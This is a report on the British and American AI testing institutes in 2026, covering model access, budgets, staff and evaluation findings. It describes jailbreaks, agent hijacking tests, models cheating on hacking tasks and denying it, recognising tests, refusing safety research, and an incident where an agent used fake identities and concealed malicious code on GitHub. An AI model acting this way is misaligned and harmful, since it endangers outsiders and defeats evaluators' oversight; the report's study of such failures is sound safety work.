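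Anthropic may also have hesitated to send the next version to UK AISI because of what happened in the institute's own tests in July. Mythos 5 and other models took unauthorised actions against people outside the test (UK AISI, 2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on them.

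This was probably a contributing factor at most. Anthropic had not stopped all outside testing of this kind, since it let three private companies attack Fable 5.1's filters against hacking before release. The American request also covered OpenAI.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the British early access to models without angering the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on the Telegraph's report. Butcher writes that, according to the Telegraph, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes for the change, which covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

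The 17 days are counted from one newspaper report to another, so the restriction probably lasted longer. If it was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days, from the model's launch to the report of the reversal. The institute could still test models once they were publicly available, but that was too late to warn the developers before launch.

Neither the ONCD's original request nor the reversal appears to have changed any law, but at least one company seems to have complied with the request. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful, because earlier in the year the government had temporarily stopped it from giving foreigners access to its latest models. After the reversal, companies could still refuse the British, and the White House could still make the same request again.

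### Which models the institutes had early in 2026

System cards are the best public evidence of who tested a model before release, but they differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic's card for the June models has four sections on tests by UK AISI, while its *System Card* for the 5.1 models has none. The outside testers named in the 5.1 card include the private companies Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan.

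The British institute had regained access to Anthropic's models by November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the system card, lists a section on UK AISI's tests in the part of the card about the model's behaviour. This is better evidence that access had resumed than the October reports, which all depended on the Telegraph, but it does not show whether the institute got more time than it had in June.

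Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April, is hard to classify in a count of tests before release. Anthropic never offered it to the general public and let only a limited set of partners use it, for defensive security work. UK AISI reported results for a newer version about a month after the launch (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute was therefore testing a model that some companies already had but most people could not use.

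Jones reports that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, which is the best evidence on when the testing took place. OpenAI refers in its safety overview to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", meaning attempts to get past the model's safeguards.

CAISI's tests are harder to trace. The contents pages of the two Anthropic cards do not mention CAISI, and its own announcements give totals rather than lists of models. The official who said that American policy was to review every new frontier model implied that the government had seen all the recent ones, but did not say which agency had tested them. The word "probably" in the table's American column is based mainly on that remark.

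| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Did CAISI or another US agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Unclear, but it tested a newer version by mid-May | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, but its tests of the filters were unfinished | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | No | Probably |
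| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Probably, since it tested the model that week | Probably |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not | Probably |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | Probably |

The table covers only two developers, both of which have worked with the institutes since 2024, so it probably makes access look better than it is across the industry. Even for these two, UK AISI appears to have missed several important models in a single month.

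### Whether developers gain enough to keep sharing

Sceptics said in 2023 and 2024 that voluntary access would fail because companies would cooperate only when it suited them. Supporters replied that cooperating usually would suit companies, because government testers find problems that companies want to fix.

There is good evidence that developers benefit from the testing. CAISI found new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and according to the summary of OpenAI's statement, outside testers worked with the company's engineers to fix weaknesses as they found them. In June 2026 Anthropic published UK AISI's account of getting past the company's new filters within hours, even though the result was unflattering, and said it wanted more such tests.

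But a company can buy some of this help elsewhere. When UK AISI did not test the 5.1 models, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's filters and sent more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, and Gray Swan used an automated attacker. Anthropic had contracted outside testers for this work, which raises the long-standing concern about companies evaluating their own models. Private testers may also lack governments' secret knowledge about weapons. Still, a developer that mainly wants to find weaknesses in its filters can manage without a government institute for one release, and perhaps for several.

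Companies also have legal reasons to use outside testers. Anthropic does its external testing under a compliance framework that covers California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. These rules do not give UK AISI a right to the company's models, but they make some outside testing useful to a developer that has to show regulators how it assesses risk. Some seemingly voluntary cooperation with UK AISI may therefore depend on Californian and EU law.

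The sceptics were too pessimistic about companies' willingness to share their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly given the institutes models before release, and Anthropic resumed sharing models with UK AISI after the White House changed its mind. Early critics worried mostly that companies would be reluctant, and said much less about the risk that a friendly government would tell willing companies to stop. A British law requiring access might not have helped, because Anthropic would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and it depends far more on the American one.

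The sceptics have a stronger case on timing. A developer that benefits from testing will hand over a model, but each week of delay costs it sales and may let a rival launch first. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model while a capable government team was still testing its new filters and making progress against them.

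## Money, staff and expertise

UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many people as its American counterpart. Both institutes have hired researchers from the leading AI companies, which some sceptics in 2023 thought governments could not do.

### What each government has spent

British ministers promised to hold the AI Security Institute's funding at its 2024–25 level, and so far they seem to have exceeded that. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated in October 2024 that the institute's funding was about £50 million a year, according to veda.ng, a personal website. By mid-2026 the institute reported a budget of £66 million a year.

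The government's longer-term plans are on a similar scale. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's share of the June 2025 settlement was £240 million, or £60 million a year if spread evenly over the four years from April 2026. Just before the October Budget, ministers promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spends the new money over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to about £100 million a year. That would still be less than the Ada Lovelace Institute thought a proper testing system would cost.

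The American budget has barely changed. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, a partly machine-written reference page, lists US AISI's early budget as $10 million and its request for 2025 as $82.7 million. The requested amount would have been close to what Britain spends now, but Congress was still providing $10 million in 2026. The Manifold traders who doubted that Congress would raise the 2026 budget were right.

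| Year | UK AISI | US AISI, later CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About £50 million (CSIS estimate) | $10 million |
| 2025 | £240 million allotted for later years | $82.7 million requested |
| 2026 | £66 million, with another £120 million promised in October | About $15 million, a third of it borrowed |

The government was asking NIST to recruit some of the world's most sought-after researchers while the agency was short of money. In March 2024 the Washington Post reported that black mould had driven some staff out of their offices, and that researchers were sleeping in their laboratories to protect their work during power cuts. Congress cut NIST's budget the same month.

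### The 2026 budgets compared

The ratios of six to one and three to one come from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy. It puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for new government computer systems. When the loan runs out, the budget will fall to $10 million unless someone replaces the money.

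The official British figure of £66 million for UK AISI is consistent with its having almost six times CAISI's $15 million budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £66 million is $88.6 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's budget.

The staff numbers are less certain, because two government job adverts from 2026 give different figures. The Civil Service's *Director AISI* puts the British institute's staff at approximately 200, while the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed in April, puts it at around 250. One of the figures may include people on loan or on short contracts. Transformer does not give a headcount for CAISI, but reports that the British institute has "more than three times its staff", which means CAISI has less than a third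 of the British total.

| | If UK AISI has 200 staff | If UK AISI has 250 staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's staff | At most 66 | At most 83 |
| UK AISI's budget per person | £330,000 ($443,000) | £264,000 ($354,000) |
| CAISI's budget per person | At least $227,000 | At least $181,000 |

On either count, UK AISI has at most about twice as much money per person as CAISI, so most of the difference between their budgets comes from the number of staff. The gap in resources per tester may be smaller still, because UK AISI's budget probably also pays for some grants to outside researchers, and CAISI can call on experts from other American agencies.

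A bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, still less than a quarter of the British budget.

### Institutes in other countries

CAISI's budget is small compared with UK AISI's but normal for an institute of this kind. According to veda.ng, CSIS found in 2024 that most of these institutes had around $10 million a year and that Britain's was the exception.

*AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned web page, lists budgets of S$10 million a year for Singapore's institute and CA$50 million over five years for Canada's, each somewhat less than US$10 million a year. South Korea's institute has more than 30 staff. France's institute, INESIA, created in January 2025, involves the existing national measurement laboratory, LNE, in its evaluations, so other budgets probably cover part of the cost. For Japan, the best guide is the CSIS estimate of around $10 million. All these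 figures are second-hand and rough.

Expectations that governments would severely underfund their testing institutes were wrong about Britain but mostly right about other countries. The United States matters most because its government could easily afford to spend more and most of the leading developers are based there.

### Computing power

Testers also need computers. UK AISI has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion, or about $2 billion. It shares these national facilities with other researchers, so the figure is a better guide to what the institute could use than to what it does use.

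The developers have far more to spend. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, about 250 times the value of the British machines. Companies do not always carry out plans of that size, but the gap is still enormous. The Treasury announced in October that OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new British biosecurity laboratory, separate from UK AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is about three times UK AISI's annual budget.

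An institute does not need a budget as large as a developer's, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. But AI agents often do better with more time and more attempts, so testers who cannot afford long runs may underestimate what a rich attacker could do with the same model.

### How Britain hires its testers

British departments must normally hire civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, and the process is slow. In 2024 UK AISI raised this problem with the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rules. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying.

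The law allows exceptions. Departments could already make them without the Civil Service Commission's approval for up to two years in posts below the higher senior grades, as the Commission (2024) told department heads in a letter. For higher posts they needed approval in advance, which is awkward when a candidate has another offer.

The Commission responded with a "class approval", which covers a type of job and a way of filling it, so UK AISI can appoint people without seeking approval for each one. In return, UK AISI has to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it appoints. The Commission first allowed a small number of these appointments, then raised the limit, and has since extended the method to other organisations.

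The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the institute reported between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment and a chief information security officer, but also several software and research engineers. Pay Band 2 is a senior grade, but a specialist can reach the threshold through salary alone.

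All 15 have temporary appointments approved for 24 months. None is on secondment, although other departments on the same list borrowed many people from law firms and universities. The early Taskforce relied partly on secondments, so by 2025 the institute seems to have become better at recruiting senior specialists directly. Many of these approvals will run out during 2027, and UK AISI will then have to extend them, find these people another route into the civil service, or replace them.

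The AI Security Institute also has its own pay scale for researchers. According to its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance". At the top level the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay.

The allowance does not count towards the pension, so the employer contributes 28.97% of base salary only. At the top level that is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the full salary counted. Even so, a top researcher can earn more than the deputy director who runs the institute's recruitment, finances and security. The deputy director's post was advertised at £81,000 to £117,800.

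### How the American institute hires

The American institute must follow federal employment rules. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, let agencies fill several kinds of AI job without the usual ranking of candidates. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under a law on temporary exchanges. Most federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, close to UK AISI's ceiling of £145,000 (about $195,000).

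Neither route protects recruits once they arrive. US AISI's staff faced the threat of layoffs in early 2025, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February. If Longterm Wiki's figure is right, NIST laid off 73 people, far fewer than the 497 layoffs that staff had expected, but the experience cannot have helped recruitment.

### What the developers pay

The institutes pay well by public-sector standards, but less than the companies whose models they test. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is more than UK AISI's annual budget. Altman had reason to exaggerate a rival's offers, and very few researchers are offered such sums. But ordinary researchers at the leading companies can still earn several times what the institutes pay.

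Governments offer other attractions. In its job adverts, UK AISI promises early access to several companies' models, freedom to do research without pressure to produce something to sell, and influence over policy. It also says it may be able to hire people of any nationality. Its recruiters seek out people at AI companies and start-ups who would not normally consider working for a government.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute has brought top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. As evidence, it links to an article in which the Civil Service Commission praises its own scheme. The names and careers of the people who joined are better evidence.

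### Who took the jobs

In mid-2026, several of UK AISI's leaders had experience in frontier AI. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI and was the prime minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

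The institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Hogarth had started with one frontier AI researcher.

Some of the staff are young, as critics of the early job adverts expected. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, was 25 when the New York Times visited for a report that The Star carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Youth is weak evidence of inexperience in this field, since many of the methods are only a few years old. Davies's team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

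CAISI has fewer well-known staff, but they include its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. He was still there in mid-2026, more than two years after joining and well past the one year that Manifold traders had been betting on. Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

Eric Schmidt's doubts about government expertise were therefore a poor guide to what governments could do. Critics of public pay were right about the size of the pay gap but overestimated its effect. A few dozen capable people are enough to run serious tests, and some will accept a large pay cut for a few years. The evidence for this is weaker for CAISI than for UK AISI, because CAISI has published much less about its staff.

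### Changes at the top

Keeping a leader has proved harder than finding testers, especially in Washington. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed Burns after four days, and one reason given was the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The government had recruited the kind of expert it was expected to be unable to attract, then dismissed Burns for political reasons. This may discourage other researchers at frontier companies from joining.

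Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July after about three months. Neither Fall nor the Commerce Department publicly explained why. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) described the job as a key post that nobody could hold for long.

The department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the centre. Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, had only just joined NIST, which announced the new director's confirmation on 6 July (NIST, 2026). Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. More than three months later, in early November, the Associated Press still described a division without a permanent leader.

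Beaumont had been interim director of the British institute since September 2025, and in 2026 the government advertised for a permanent director to run policy, national security and operations. The director would be an equal partner of a chief research officer, who would lead the science. This arrangement lets a researcher share control of the institute without managing its relations with ministers.

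Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. On 23 September the government made Leung the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Irving had left the post of chief scientist by October. At the end of November de Zoete and Burnikell, both directors, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

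The British institute's staff changes look like ordinary turnover in a growing organisation, although losing a chief scientist may harm its testing more than losing a director would, and other senior researchers may also leave. In Washington, the most important vacancy was the top job, and by autumn the White House was also preparing to take three of CAISI's remaining senior officials.

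## What the institutes test and what they have found

Both institutes measure how well a model can hack computers, whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and how easily a user can get past its safeguards. UK AISI also studies how AI influences the public and whether AI systems might act against the wishes of the people running them, a risk called loss of control. CAISI compares American models with foreign ones, mostly Chinese.

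### One evaluation from start to finish

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of the best documented. Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI released its findings on 17 July, according to NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method.

The testers first chose to measure general ability, hacking ability, safeguards and resistance to hijacking. In a hijacking attack, someone hides malicious instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent reading it for a user follows them.

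The testers then downloaded the weights and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers, so the tests did not depend on Z.ai's service. To rule out a mistake in this setup that could make the model look weaker than it is, they repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and got the same results.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full abilities. The testers used the settings that Z.ai recommended, including a prompt for mathematics problems. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. They also compared GLM-5.2 with American models after the developers had switched off the outer filters, because a refusal counts as a failure. The American models could still refuse by themselves, so their scores may be slightly too low.

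One set of hacking tasks was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns marks for 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

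To combine results from many different tests, CAISI borrows a method from exam design, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) together. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

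On these measures, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

In safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a published jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards). But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to build a real attack and nobody stated a malicious purpose. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these tests show only how easily someone could misuse the model without removing them.

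In the last step, the institute reports its results. CAISI could publish its results on GLM-5.2 immediately because the model was already public, but when a model is unreleased, its developer hears the results first. Until December 2025, UK AISI had shared its results mainly with the companies and within government, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Inspect, the software both institutes use

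Every evaluation of this kind needs software that gives the model its tasks, lets it use tools, records what it does and marks the results. UK AISI published Inspect, its software for this, in April 2024, and anyone can use it for free. A tester can write a new task without rebuilding everything else, run it on several models, and have another model mark the answers. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for building sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can act without reaching other computers.

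CAISI uses Inspect too. To test DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used Inspect's built-in agent, which lets a model plan a step, use a tool, read the result and plan again until it finishes or reaches its compute limit. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect.

Inspect may matter more than any single test result, because it lets outside researchers rerun a government test. It also makes British and American results easier to compare, but a flaw in the shared software could mislead both institutes.

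### What the British tests found

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The institute usually gave each model ten attempts at a task and did not name the models.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
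| Biology questions, compared with people with PhDs | About 40% below their score (2022) | About 60% above it |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved |

The biology and chemistry tests each had more than 280 open-ended questions, which the institute kept private. People with relevant PhDs scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model that scored 60% higher than the biologists got about 61% of the questions right.

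Quiz scores don't show whether a model can help someone in a laboratory, so the institute asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus, an experiment that could also help someone make a weapon. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. This is better evidence of danger than the quiz scores because it measures how much the model helps the kind of person ministers worry about. NIST is now asking for comments on draft American guidance for such "uplift" studies.

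The models also struggled to put together a complete design for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, though they could find the DNA sequences it needed.

The hacking results soon went out of date. In the December 2025 report, the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, UK AISI was reporting that it doubled every few months. The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent must carry out a long attack by itself. In 2025, models often failed after the first stage of one such attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

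UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. On the hardest, Zero Energy, the testers strengthened the network's security and did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, and that the speed of progress surprised the institute. OpenAI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, so an ordinary user could not get the same attack just by asking. Because the best models now solve Zero Energy every time they complete a run, the institute can no longer use it to measure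 how much better the next model is.

UK AISI has also found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of dangerous request, in every system it has tested. Finding a jailbreak for requests about biological weapons took ten minutes of expert work on one system and more than seven hours on another, released six months later. More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The effort the developer had put into its defences mattered most.

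Attackers can automate some of this work. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. In May a reporter whose article appeared in The Star watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm of their own.

Loss of control is harder to test. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* described such tests as "still nascent", because they must establish whether a model will misbehave, not only whether it could. The self-replication tasks in the table, which include passing a bank's identity checks and renting computers, measure ability. Models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

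In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, though two of Anthropic's models often refused to take part in the research.

### The persuasion study

In December 2025 the journal Science published UK AISI's study of political persuasion. Participants discussed political issues with a chatbot, and the researchers compared the change in their opinions with that of a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. With that training, small models that anyone can download could rival much bigger ones. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts, but it also made the model's claims less accurate.

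The study shows that a campaign could build a persuasive chatbot cheaply, but not that ordinary chatbots are misleading voters. In a separate survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research the 2024 election in the week before the vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The institute then ran experiments comparing chatbots with internet searches and found almost identical effects on people's political knowledge. Other researchers have found more worrying effects, so it is still unclear whether ordinary chatbots mislead voters.

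### How far behind the open and Chinese models are

When an open-weight model matches a closed one, anyone can use the same abilities without the closed model's filters. Governments can therefore use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate how long they have to prepare.

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, based on the performance of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which is four months older, fits the lower end of AISI's 2026 estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, independently estimates a gap of six to seven months for a later model, GLM-5.3. The estimates agree well enough for planning, but they are too rough to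 show whether the gap is still closing.

The two institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. CAISI (2026) published their assessment on 23 July.

CAISI's first major report on Chinese models came out in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

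The announcement also had a political purpose. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to declare that "American AI dominates", and part of CAISI's job is to assess the risks of relying on foreign models. Both are reasons to check whether the testers chose comparisons that favored American companies.

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is reassuring on this point. The testers chose their tests before seeing the results, and included some unpublished ones that the developer could not have trained the model on. They concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the gap looked more like two months. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which did not suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 the cost comparison had favoured the American side.

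### Whose findings appear in the system cards

In July 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

The claim about Anthropic is consistent with the June card, whose contents page lists tests by UK AISI but none by CAISI. The claim about OpenAI is plausible because UK AISI has tested the company's models since 2024.

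Among later Anthropic cards, the September one does not mention UK AISI, which had not received the models at that point, but the November one does. When a card does not mention an institute, the reason may simply be that the institute never received the model.

The same caution applies to CAISI. Transformer reports that its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government had it taken offline, which may have been too late for the card published at launch. CAISI can do classified work, and the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments in June. It can find flaws, as it did in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. UK AISI has a much stronger public record on American models, but the cards don't show how much CAISI has found and kept private.

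### Why a test can give the wrong answer

A test score may understate what a model can do. UK AISI once spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. To reach one level of success, the improved version also used only about 13% as much computing as a basic one. Testers often receive a new model only a few days before launch, which is too little time for this kind of work.

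Testers can also stop a model too early. In mid-2026 UK AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed which tasks they could solve and how fast AI seemed to be improving. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". It also admitted in the Trends Report that it often lacked the access needed to train a model further, which someone who stole the weights could do.

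A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a customer. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly. It found no model that had written down a plan to do so, but a few had recognised the test and acted differently. The search could not detect intentions that were missing from a model's written reasoning.

In April 2026 the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox and tried to keep it from working out where it was. The agent named the institute, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Better disguises can help, as in the sabotage study, where Souly and colleagues built a simulated workplace whose records none of the models could reliably tell from real ones. More capable models may detect the simulation, so the institute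 will probably have to keep improving how it disguises its tests.

Cheating produces the opposite error, because a model can score well without having the skill the test should measure. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Testers therefore have to read what a model did as well as count its successes, which takes time they are already short of.

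### The July 2026 test that reached real people

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's worst known failure, which happened during an ordinary hacking test. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and the developers' filters against hacking were off.

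Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used.

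The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of that alert, but the behaviour had already gone on for about three days, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents.

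UK AISI accepted much of the blame. In some runs, its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed to succeed, so bad instructions do not fully explain its behaviour.

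The institute told GitHub about the incident, published its account on 4 August and started building live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. It had also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes.

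Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by another partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a faulty set-up had connected it. Government staff were not unusually careless, but an institute that warns others about dangerous agents should have been monitoring its own agents.

Follow-up simulations after the incident also revealed behaviour that no planned test had found. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Newer Claude models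 behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during another hacking test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated independently. It is not publicly known whether either government institute helped. Neither UK AISI's list of publications up to late October nor NIST's list for the American centre includes a report on the break-in, though either institute could have advised privately. The American centre has since published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

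### Whether the tests make models safer

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that tests like these could not show an AI product to be safe. UK AISI's results support that view. It has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, its tests may understate what models can do, and in July 2026 it failed to foresee what its own agents would do. A good result from either institute is therefore only weak evidence that a system is safe.

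A bad result can still be useful if the developer acts on it. OpenAI's engineers fixed weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent as government testers found them, and UK AISI has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic on the security of their models. The time needed for a jailbreak increased from ten minutes to seven hours, which the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented as part of "huge strides" in safeguards. The increase is encouraging, but the figures come from two different systems and the companies had added new layers of defence themselves, so nobody can tell from them how much of the improvement was due to the institute. Attacking the same system before and after a repair would be a fairer test.

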